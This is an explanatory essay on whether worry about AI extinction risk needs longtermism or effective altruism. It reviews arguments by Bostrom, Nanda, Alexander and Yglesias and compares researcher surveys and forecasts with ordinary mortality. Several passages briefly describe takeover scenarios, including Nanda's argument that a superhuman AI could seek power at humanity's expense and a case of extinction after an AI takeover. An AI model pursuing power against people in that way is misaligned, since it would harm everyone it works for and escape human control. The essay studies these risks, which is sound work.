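# Whether concern about AI risk needs longtermism or effective altruism

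## What does the argument say, and what was it answering?

The near-term argument about AI risk is that advanced artificial intelligence may kill people who are alive today, perhaps all of them, and that this possibility is reason enough to act. Accepting it doesn't require a view about the worth of people who might live thousands of years from now. Several writers put forward versions of the argument in 2021 and 2022. Most of them belonged to, or wrote sympathetically about, effective altruism, a movement that often introduced AI risk to newcomers through moral philosophy. They thought the philosophy was mostly a hindrance.

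That movement is effective altruism, a name that also refers to a method of using evidence and impartial comparison to find where money and effort do the most good. The American journalist Matthew Yglesias, in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), published in his newsletter Slow Boring, recounts that the movement began as an effort to make people more charitable and more critical about what their donations achieve. Early on, its members debated questions such as whether mosquito nets do more good per dollar than cash for poor households. The movement took up AI later. Two people who wanted to help donors find cost-effective charities won the backing of Dustin Moskovitz, who had made a fortune from Facebook. The work he funded expanded from charities to larger causes and eventually to threats to humanity as a whole.

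Longtermism is a moral view that many people in the movement hold. The philosopher William MacAskill, who proposed the word in 2017, distinguishes a weak and a strong version in a comment under Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). The weak version, longtermism proper, treats protecting the interests of future generations as a key moral priority for people today, while strong longtermism treats it as *the* key priority. The difference is large in practice, since a person can accept the weak version and still spend most of her money on people alive today.

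An existential risk is the risk of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only the risk that every human dies. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* says that writers often use these terms interchangeably, and recommends saying "extinction" when one means extinction. The people who made the near-term argument mostly did not follow this advice.

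Finally, the person-affecting view is that an act is good or bad only through its effects on particular people. Creating additional happy people then has no value in itself, since nobody is worse off for never having existed. The underlying intuition, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *person affecting views*, is that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. In principle this differs from caring only about people now alive, because a child who will be born next year whatever we do also counts. The two nearly coincide in practice, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2003, because any act with large effects on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and so who is born. It therefore makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off.

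### The case from future populations

Bostrom's remark comes from *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the paper that did most to tie existential risk to the size of the future. The paper begins with the lives lost by delaying space settlement. Suppose that each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10¹⁰ people. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than 10¹³ possible lives would be lost for every second humanity delayed settling it. If computers could run human minds, the figure would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible would therefore seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

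Bostrom then argued that the opposite follows, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. A one-percentage-point increase in the probability that humanity ever reaches the stars is therefore worth at least one percent of a billion years, and he concluded that it would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. For this kind of utilitarian, all of morality reduces to minimizing existential risk. Later writers kept that conclusion but somewhat blurred the argument for it. According to the Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, people now typically use the phrase to mean the value lost through extinction, whereas Bostrom coined it to mean the value lost through delay.

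The same paper has a section that readers in 2022 could have used as a starting point. There Bostrom asks what follows for a utilitarian who holds the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see the settled galaxy, then sudden extinction is bad because it cuts an average of perhaps 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He considered that a huge disaster, though of the same broad order as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and where a given person should put her efforts would depend on detailed comparisons. (He went on to consider the chance that living people might survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, which brings speed back into the reckoning.)

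The near-term reason for worrying about extinction is as old as the long-term one and appears within a few pages of it. But in 2003 people lacked a reason to think the danger was both likely and close. By 2022 many people in the field believed they had one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose work the Moskovitz money supported, had published a forecast known as *Biological Anchors*, which used what is known about the computing brains do to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Alexander quotes it as giving a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052, and Yglesias reports that she had since brought her median forward to 2040.

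Introductions to the subject were still out of date. Alexander's somewhat unkind summary was that a newcomer who asked about AI would first hear that her descendants in the year 30,000 might matter morally exactly as much as she did.

### Nanda, Alexander and Yglesias

In February 2022 Neel Nanda, a researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, proposed dropping all of this from the opening pitch. His post, *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, rests on two factual claims, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that biological risks, chiefly engineered pandemics, have at least a 0.1% chance. He holds that either claim, if true, is enough to support most of what effective altruists recommend in practice, including the suggestion that people spend their careers on AI or biology.

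His case for the first figure starts with the brain, which shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Evolution built it under constraints such as scarce energy and the width of the birth canal. Engineers may do better, and nothing suggests that human intelligence is the maximum. A species that is no longer the most intelligent may end up like gorillas, which survive because humans want them to. Specifying the right goal for a machine is notoriously hard. A system with superhuman skill at important tasks, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of how power works could have an incentive to seek power at humanity's expense. Nanda finds this argument plausible enough to support 1%, though not conclusive. His own estimate is 10–20%, with high uncertainty. For biology, which he says he has thought about much less, he offers 0.1% as a reasonable lower bound.

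Nanda gives no calculation to show why 1% is enough and half a percent is not, or why his threshold for biology is a tenth of his threshold for AI. The thresholds look like lower bounds that he is prepared to defend in conversation. Whether a 1% risk is large enough to base a career on also depends on what the career would achieve and what else the person could do instead.

The post persuaded its readers partly because of who wrote it. Nanda works full time on reducing AI risk and expects that work to account for most of the good he does. He is also "highly skeptical of total utilitarianism" (the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being), feels some sympathy for person-affecting views, and gives people now alive somewhat more weight than people of the near future and much more than people of the distant future. He reports that these disagreements with his colleagues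 make almost no important difference to what he does. His case is decent evidence that a person can reach the conclusion without the premises, but weak evidence that most people would, since he already knew the field and found its factual claims convincing.

Two months later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, put the idea more briefly, writing that if you are under about fifty, unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) "might kill you and everyone you know". He makes the same point about pandemics and nuclear war, and notes that most projects that self-described long-term funders support aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years. A July 2022 post went further and named AI as its author's most likely cause of an early death.

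His post contains two theses, and they need separate treatment because the evidence for one is no evidence for the other.

One thesis is about presentation. When talking to people who are not philosophers, Alexander prefers to speak of existential risk, because they can immediately see why it is frightening without accepting any contested philosophy. This also focuses disagreement on the useful question of whether there really is a high chance that we all die soon. He adds that philosophers who are actually motivated by longtermism should say so.

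The other thesis is that longtermism does lead to different conclusions from "thoughtful short-termism", but only rarely, and in ways that seldom affect real decisions. Alexander concedes that a longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by a hundredth of a percentage point a year, since the gain compounds over centuries, or to shift a civilization's values gradually. But he says few longtermists do either, because they expect AI to transform or end civilization within about a hundred years. If so, someone who cares about the next million years and someone who cares about the next hundred both need to get through the coming century.

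Alexander had to invent an artificial case to make longtermists disagree with people who count only the living. In it, one can either lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the first option is worth a billion times one tenth, or 100 million deaths averted. The second is worth 1% of ten billion, which is also 100 million. Someone who counts only the living is therefore indifferent, while a longtermist also counts the generations that would never be born and finds the second option far better. But Alexander says that nobody is ever offered a certain escape from poverty for a billion people, and that he included it only to make the two totals equal.

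Alexander's more realistic comparison uses charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse that would kill seven billion people is worth 7,000 lives, which such charities could save for about $30 million. A donor who counts only the living should therefore prefer work on preventing extinction whenever $30 million buys more than a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk. Alexander thinks it probably buys much more, but he gives no evidence for that, and his second thesis depends heavily on it. If the money bought less, only a longtermist would still have a reason to fund the work.

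Either thesis could be true without the other. Talk of imminent death might win over audiences and still hide a real difference about what to do. Or the two outlooks might recommend the same acts while the public responds better to talk of future generations, a possibility MacAskill raised in his reply. The second thesis is also conditional, which Nanda states more plainly than Alexander does. If a reader rejects the probabilities, the moral claims about the future may become much more important, and she should also disagree with most of how the movement allocates its resources.

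Yglesias took up the question as an outsider, after reading MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and its press coverage. He had previously described concern about AI as a philosophical claim about time horizons, and he now thought that was a mistake. People who work on AI risk claim that current research may well lead to human extinction within 20 to 40 years. This factual claim is highly controversial, but adding that we should try hard to prevent extinction doesn't make it more so.

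To illustrate this, Yglesias imagines that someone studying a mosquito-net programme discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. She would need to persuade others that the discovery was real, but they would not need to share the outlook that had led her to study mosquito nets. He contrasts this with the movement's original message, where the facts were hardly in dispute. Nobody doubts that Burundi is poorer than Baltimore, so people who still give to the Baltimore aquarium either have different values or have not thought about it, and changing their minds requires an argument about values.

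The parasite in this story is *very likely* to kill everyone, which is a much stronger assumption than Nanda's 1%. At a high probability, it is hard to think of a value system under which ignoring the threat would be acceptable. At 1%, some people might reasonably ignore it if they have other urgent uses for their time. Nanda agrees that people can reasonably disagree about putting large resources into averting a disaster that might never have happened.

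### The argument in premises

None of the three sets the argument out formally. Put together from what they wrote, it has five premises.

1. **Probability.** There is at least a certain chance, which Nanda sets at 1%, that AI will cause human extinction or a disaster close to it.
2. **Nearness.** That chance falls within the lifetimes of people now alive.
3. **Victims.** The disaster would kill those people: the reader, her family, and everyone or nearly everyone else.
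4. **Tractability.** Money, work or law can reduce the chance by enough to matter.
5. **Norm.** One has strong reason to reduce such a chance of one's own death, or of everybody's, if one can do so at a reasonable cost.

It follows that there is strong reason to act against AI risk now.

All three writers say that their dispute with outsiders is over the premises about probability and nearness. Nearness also replaces the vast future in Bostrom's argument. In his calculation, a tiny change in probability mattered because it affected 10²³ future people. This argument counts only the roughly eight billion people alive now, so the probabilities can't be tiny. A 1% chance of everyone dying means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means 8 million. By comparison, Nanda puts the death toll of COVID-19 at 15 million.

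The argument needs a separate premise about victims because, although extinction in our lifetimes would kill us, AI could also ruin humanity's prospects while killing few people or none. A stable worldwide tyranny that ran on AI surveillance could do this. The near-term argument as Alexander phrases it does not cover such cases. Someone who fears them must either appeal to future generations or argue separately about what it would be like for people alive today to live under such a regime for the rest of their lives.

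Tractability is the weakest part of the argument in the original texts. It matters because people may be right to dread a danger that nobody can reduce, but such a danger gives them no reason to change jobs or write to a legislator. Nanda asserts tractability in a side note and concedes that work done now is much less likely to help if powerful AI comes from a technique nobody has invented yet. Alexander is optimistic about what $30 million buys, but his post offers no support for that optimism.

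The five-premise version deliberately leaves open whether its norm rests on a prudential or a moral reason. "You" in Alexander's phrase appeals to prudence, and "everyone you know" brings in ordinary concern for family and friends. These two grounds have different weaknesses. My own 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe gives me a reason to want the risk lower, but my efforts will change it only by a minute amount, so self-interest alone may not justify much effort. If other people's deaths count as well, the benefit of that minute change is multiplied by billions.

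Nanda defends the norm by pointing to bridges and aircraft, which everybody agrees should have safety records far better than one failure in a thousand. He notes that this relies on a weaker principle than the rule that one should always maximize expected value, and he is right that people who have never heard of that rule accept the weaker principle. However, the comparison fits some agents better than others. We demand safe bridges from those who build them and the authorities that license them, but we do not usually think that every passer-by has to become a bridge inspector.

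### Three conclusions of different strength

"Strong reason to act" is vague, and much of the later disagreement comes from people reading it in different ways. On the most modest reading, the argument supports a concern claim, that AI risk deserves serious concern and the people who work on it are not cranks. A stronger policy claim is that governments should do much more about AI risk. The priority claim is the most demanding, that AI risk should come before other ways of doing good.

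If the five premises are true, the concern claim follows from them alone. Even someone who doubts that the danger can be reduced might accept the claim, since finding out whether it can be reduced is a form of concern.

The policy claim depends on premises about costs and about what governments should do. Carl Shulman argued in 2021 that the tests governments already apply to safety spending would justify spending far more on AI risk. This argument doesn't require comparing that spending with buying mosquito nets. A government that can afford both flood defences and vaccines only has to show that the extra spending is worth its cost.

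The priority claim needs a sixth premise, that no other use of the same money or effort would do more good. The size of the danger alone cannot establish this. Nanda's 1% is easy to confuse with the 1% in Alexander's story about nuclear war, but Nanda's is the size of the whole risk, while Alexander's is the amount of risk that somebody's choice removes. A career or a donation removes only a small part of the whole risk, and the comparison with poverty or disease depends on the size of that part.

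Nanda wants to establish the priority claim. He writes that reducing these risks is the biggest priority, and he hopes newcomers will choose careers in AI and biology. But his caveats concede that someone who agreed with his arguments could justifiably rank climate change, faster scientific and economic progress, global poverty or factory farming higher. Given that concession, the two probability claims make reducing these risks a serious candidate for the biggest priority, but they are not enough to show that it is.

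Alexander comes closer to saying that where the priority claim is true, it is usually also true for people who count only the living. Yglesias declines to argue for the priority claim. Eli Lifland had tested the near-term case in August 2022 and concluded that one does need to count future people to put existential risk first. Yglesias answered that the idea of prioritizing is "a little bit fake", because a typical person's efforts against AI risk run into sharply diminishing returns. As a columnist he can and does say publicly that the problem is serious, but saying it five times a week would only bore his readers. He gives a tenth of his newsletter's subscription revenue to a GiveWell fund. He observes that in one sense he is doing nearly everything he can about AI, and in another he is barely doing anything.

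This is a fair description of many people's situation, and it explains why the concern claim and the priority claim can feel the same to someone with few ways of helping. But people with real alternatives still have to compare causes. A graduate choosing between AI research and epidemiology cannot do both, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on two causes.

### What one can do without

"You don't need longtermism" often stands in for three separate claims, and a person may accept one and reject the others.

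A person can reject longtermism, giving no special weight, or no weight at all, to generations not yet born, and still be a utilitarian. She can add up benefits and harms impartially among the eight billion people now alive, which is roughly what Bostrom's person-affecting utilitarian does. Such a utilitarian would compare the 80 million expected deaths with the deaths from malaria and tuberculosis.

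One can accept the norm in the argument without accepting utilitarianism, the view that one must produce the greatest total good. A parent who wants her children to grow up can accept it, and so can a citizen who thinks that no company may gamble with other people's lives. Longtermism doesn't require utilitarianism either. Bostrom noted that utilitarians are not the only ones who should mind the loss of a vast future, since a person who values friendship, noble character or beauty, and who thinks that more of them is better, will reach a similar view. One can reject either longtermism or utilitarianism and keep the other, though critics sometimes treat them as a single view.

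Effective altruism is harder to classify because it is both a movement and a method. People can fear a lethal technology without joining the movement, as the parasite example illustrates. But anyone who makes the priority claim is already using something like the method, because defending a ranking of causes requires comparing how much good they do, which is what effective altruists recommend. That person may compare more crudely than effective altruists do, and may never have heard the term. The concern claim doesn't require this comparison.

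Nanda was writing for effective altruists about how to recruit others, though he is often quoted in support of leaving effective altruism out. He wanted to move longtermism out of the introduction, but still wanted recruits to learn to compare causes and think for themselves. He worried that a movement that taught only the conclusion about AI and biology, without the habit of searching for the best cause, might fail to notice the next important problem, but he judged his proposal worth that risk.

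### An objection from the definition of existential risk

Alexander and Nanda both offer "existential risk" as the plain alternative to longtermism. But nearly everyone in the field defines an existential risk as a risk to humanity's *long-term* potential. Saying that AI poses one is therefore a claim about the distant future, and treating it as terrible for that reason means caring about the distant future. On this objection, the supposed alternative is longtermism under another name. The confusion is natural, partly because "existential" sounds like "extinction" and partly because the threat is near in time, while most of what it threatens, by this definition, is far off.

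The objection is correct about the terminology. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys possible definitions of the term. She observes that when analysts classify early extinction or a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, they are thinking primarily of its effects across the whole future, and the deaths in the event itself, however many, are secondary. She also notes that it is unclear what a person-affecting view implies about how bad extinction is. So someone with Nanda's sympathies who adopts the concept cannot assume that its usual moral weight comes with it.

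The argument still works if "existential risk" is replaced with "extinction" or "global catastrophe". None of the five premises mentions humanity's potential. They require that AI may soon kill everyone, or a very large number of people, and the replacement terms describe that without referring to later centuries. Nanda's opening summary uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation for existential risk, but the body of the post restates the same thresholds as chances of human extinction, which is the wording his reasoning supports.

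The substitution also changes which disasters count. It leaves out existential catastrophes that kill nobody. Convergence Analysis quotes an example from Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), in which humanity irrevocably gives up all further technological progress. Humanity might then lose most of what it could have become, though no one need die of it. Everyone could also die without an existential catastrophe occurring. Greaves remarks that human extinction after an AI takeover need not qualify if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went very well. Enough value would remain by the impartial standard behind the definition, even though Alexander's reader and everyone she knows would be dead.

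The argument also covers other disasters, especially those that kill most people but leave survivors. Nanda admits that literal extinction is a very high bar, since even Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines would have to die, and that it is much easier to argue that something could kill almost everyone. He adds that the distinction matters a lot to a longtermist but less to him, because the collapse of civilization already seems to him bad enough to spend a life preventing.

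Yglesias traces this difference to Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern debate about future people. Parfit thought most of us would regard a nuclear war that kills 99.9% of humanity and one that kills 100% as similar outcomes. He disagreed, because survivors could rebuild. (Yglesias puts their number at 70 million, which is roughly what a 99% death toll would leave; 99.9% would leave about 8 million.) Yglesias also shows where such reasoning can lead. Suppose that killing half of humanity today would cut the chance of eventual extinction from 0.001% to 0.0001%. If we only add up expected lives, the killing saves more than it takes once the future holds more than about 440 trillion people, a number that Bostrom's estimates exceed many times over. Most people find that conclusion monstrous. Someone who starts from the deaths of people now alive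 does not reach it, and sees the difference between 99.9% and 100% as about 8 million more deaths.

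## How likely and how soon must an AI catastrophe be?

Someone who counts only people now alive avoids Yglesias's monstrous conclusion, but she can no longer make up for a small probability with an enormous future. Suppose AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing human extinction. To a longtermist who expects a hundred trillion people to live after us, that risk costs a hundred billion expected lives, about twelve times the present population of the Earth. Even at one in a million it costs 100 million. If only people now alive count, the 8 million expected deaths at one in a thousand shrink to 8,000 at one in a million, about as many as die on the world's roads every two or three days. (A very large probability may cause the longtermist trouble, since, as the philosopher David Thorstad has argued, a humanity that faces high risk century after century has a short expected future.)

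Delay weakens the near-term argument too. A 25-year-old can expect roughly 55 more years of life. If a catastrophe has probability p and comes d years from now, her expected loss is about p × (55 − d) years. For a 10% chance of death ten years from now, that is four and a half years. For a 1% chance it is about five months, and for a 0.1% chance, 16 days. If the same catastrophe comes forty years from now, the losses fall to a year and a half, 55 days and less than a week. The thirty-year delay hardly matters to a longtermist. It also matters less to a person who cares about everybody alive when the catastrophe comes, including children born in the meantime. That concern includes some future people, but it is still a long way from longtermism.

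So the near-term argument needs little moral philosophy, but it does need a roughly correct forecast. William MacAskill raised this concern in his reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. If AI progress slowed considerably over the next ten years and the near-term risk no longer looked high, he wrote, people who had joined out of fear of imminent extinction would do something else, and those who had recruited them would get a bad reputation. He would rather promote beliefs he does not expect to give up within a decade. This is a good reason for longtermists to be careful about how they recruit. But someone who only wanted to avoid a disaster in her own lifetime would be right to change plans when the danger recedes.

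### The chance of dying before fifty

How high the forecast has to be depends on what one compares it with. In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the pseudonymous writer AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022) compared the risk from AI with the other things that might kill him, using figures for a 23-year-old man in Britain over the following thirty years. He took the chance that transformative AI would arrive by each year from Cotra's *Biological Anchors* forecast and multiplied it by 7.9%, the chance of an existential catastrophe given that such AI arrives, which he drew from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. This gave a 3.7% chance of catastrophe by 2052, which implies a chance of about 47% that transformative AI would exist by then.

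British actuarial tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else over the same period. If he did die within thirty years, the chance that AI would be the cause was 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%. The claim in the post's title can be true even though this is below half, because no other single cause accounts for more than about a quarter of deaths. The largest of them would have about a 1.3% chance of killing him, compared with 3.7% for AI.

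The same calculation works for someone who is 25 today and wants to reach 50. According to recent British life tables, a man of that age has about a 4% chance of dying before 50, and a woman about 2.5%. In American tables, the chance is about 5.5% for both sexes together. The table below shows the share of all deaths before 50 that AI would cause at three levels of risk.

| Chance that AI kills you before 50 | British woman | British man | American |
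|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 29% | 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 80% | 71% | 65% |

The risk of death from AI equals the risk from all other causes combined when it reaches 2.5% for the British woman, 4% for the British man and 5.5% for the American. AI becomes the largest single cause at a much lower risk. If the largest other cause accounts for a quarter of deaths, AI overtakes it for the British man at about 1%, which is one way to defend Nanda's threshold of 1%.

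A 0.1% risk from AI would raise the man's chance of dying before 50 from 4% to 4.1%. The increase is roughly equal to his chance of dying in a road accident over the same years. Few people plan their lives around a risk of this size, although governments do regulate such risks.

The 2022 calculation has weaknesses, several of which its author listed. The only serious estimates of AI risk came from people already disposed to worry about it, so the figures were plausibly much too high. But his own guess was higher than the ones he used. He put the chance of catastrophe at 25% once such AI arrived and thought the AI would probably arrive by 2040, which together give at least a 12.5% chance of catastrophe.

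A commenter pointed out a more basic problem, which is that Carlsmith's 7.9% is the chance of an *existential* catastrophe. He was mainly concerned with humanity losing control of its future, which people might survive. If such an event killed half of those alive, the 3.7% would fall to about 1.9%, and AI's share of early deaths would fall from 41% to 26%. The title would still be true, but only narrowly.

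### What researchers and forecasters estimate

To use the table, a reader needs the probability of an AI catastrophe by about 2050, multiplied by the share of people it would kill. The available surveys provide only part of the information needed to estimate this.

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Its main question about risk, as worded in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors*, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that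 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. When three versions of the question are pooled, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organizers removed those they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues.

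The survey's main question is of limited use here because it gives no date and combines extinction with disempowerment, which would not necessarily kill people. A researcher who expects disaster in 2150 can give the same 10% answer as one who expects it in 2035. Suppose that half of the 10% falls before 2050, and that the catastrophe would on average kill half of the people alive. A 25-year-old's risk of dying in it before 2050 is then 10% × ½ × ½, or 2.5%, which is break-even for the British woman and below break-even for the man. Both halves are made up for illustration, and the survey has no better figures. A reader who thinks disempowerment would usually leave people alive would use a smaller second factor.

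Nanda concedes that literal extinction is a very high bar. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports this by pointing out that a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. The distinction between extinction and a lesser catastrophe matters less to someone estimating her own chance of survival, since a disaster that kills nine people in ten is nearly as dangerous to her as one that kills everybody.

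Forecasts that specify both a death toll and a date are therefore more useful. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members of a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They considered two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

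Somebody who is 25 in 2026 will be 49 in 2050, so these numbers fit the table well. Her risk of dying in the catastrophe would be about a tenth of its probability if it killed just over a tenth of humanity, and equal to its probability if it killed everyone. Her risk is therefore between 0.1% and 1% in the slow scenario and between 0.5% and 5% in the rapid one. On the median expert's figures, AI is as likely to kill the British man early as all other causes combined only if progress is rapid and the disaster kills at least four people in five.

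It is hard to tell how much weight the rapid scenario deserves. The closest figure to a probability in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* is 23%. The average expert expects that share of the panel to say, in 2030, that the world most resembles a rapid scenario. The institute first published the figure as the scenario's probability, then corrected the wording after a critic noticed the difference.

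People who work on AI safety usually give much higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). A 25-year-old British man has less than a 1% chance of dying from other causes in that decade, so on Hubinger's estimate AI is more than ten times as likely to kill him as all other causes combined.

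Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that risk absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts it at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that both spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that its sample is unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

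An earlier poll of 44 people who worked on AI risk, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, also found high estimates, with median answers of 20% and 30% to its two questions. But both questions were about the future losing most of its value, which is the longtermist's concern, so the answers are weak evidence of how many people would die.

Lower thresholds for catastrophe produce higher probabilities, which can mislead in the other direction. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But the examples given of such harm were more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, so a 10% chance of that many adds roughly 0.001 percentage points to an average person's risk of dying.

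### Forecast dates in 2022 and now

Writers in 2022 relied heavily on Cotra's forecast of an even chance by 2052, which is now mostly of historical interest. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports that their estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

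However, other researchers in the same surveys estimated when machines could take over every *occupation*. In 2023 their estimate was 2116, and in the latest round it was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the survey's organizers do not know why the answers are so far apart. The gap matters for the near-term argument because someone who is 25 today will be 41 in 2042 but 97, if still alive, in 2098.

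In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends against quoting a single median year for such forecasts. He combines answers to the tasks and occupations questions from an earlier survey round, and summarises the experts as giving a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. On those forecasts, most of the danger could easily come after a young adult turns fifty, though much of it would still come within her lifetime.

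Some specialists expect it far sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. According to the forecast's title, the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, will come in 2027 after all. These dates are for the arrival of a technology that might cause a catastrophe, perhaps years later, or might never cause one.

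The probability of a catastrophe also depends on when the technology arrives. The 2022 post used 7.9% whatever the arrival year, but its author thought this was probably wrong, because an early arrival would leave less time to make AI safe. Both pessimists and optimists on the institute's panel likewise wrote that faster progress raises the risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt. If so, a forecast of earlier arrival strengthens the near-term argument because it implies that a catastrophe would be both sooner and more likely, and a slowdown would weaken the argument for the same reasons.

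### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The estimates above range from well under 1% to about 50%, and some critics think we should use none of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of many similar drivers, but no set of past events clearly resembles an AI catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes it look more rigorous than it is.

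Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a good forecasting record solves the problem. Forecasters earn such records on fairly common events, such as elections and wars. Testing whether a forecaster who says 1% should have said 0.01% would require a very large number of forecasts about very rare events. They conclude that governments should not restrict what people do because of these probabilities, since citizens can reasonably reject them. They do support policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

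The surveys themselves provide plenty of evidence for their view. A change of wording moved the predicted date of full automation by 56 years. Selection also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of around 50% among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complain that just asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

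*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that counting experts who share the same biases is a poor substitute for evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) illustrates the problem. It asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer matched that of the researchers in the latest survey. The models can hardly count as 241 independent forecasters, because they all learned from human writing, often from the same texts, and human experts also influence each other through what they write.

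The same dispute arose in the comments on the 2022 post. One commenter called the chart misleading because it put death rates counted from real deaths beside guesses about something that had never happened. Another noted that if the AI estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, AI's share of the author's risk of dying young might be anything from 6% to 87%, and said this range did not justify the post's title.

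AISafetyIsNotLongtermist answered that an uncertain estimate could just as easily be too low as too high. It said the medical figures were also less certain than they appeared, because they assumed thirty years without a major war, a worse pandemic or a medical breakthrough. It added that governments need some way to compare the risk of nuclear war with more mundane risks, even though any model of nuclear war is speculative.

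This reply is right that uncertainty does not make a risk small. Someone who can't choose between 0.1%, 1% and 10% might give each a third of her confidence. Her overall probability would then be their average, 3.7%, which is close to break-even for the British man. She would be wrong to act as though the lowest figure were true just because she is unsure. But nine tenths of that average comes from the 10% figure. If she gives that figure a twentieth of her confidence and splits the rest equally between the other two, the average drops to about 1%. Her conclusion depends on how seriously she takes the pessimists, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say she has no good way to decide this.

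Narayanan and Kapoor's objection weakens some conclusions more than others. The claim that AI is a young person's most likely cause of death is true only if the risk is above about 1%, and nobody can show that it is that high. A longtermist argument can rely on a much less precise estimate. Justifying concern about AI risk also takes less evidence, because it is enough that informed people cannot rule out a risk of around 1%, and the surveys support that. A government needs a better justification for forbidding something than for funding research or inspecting AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly about forbidding.

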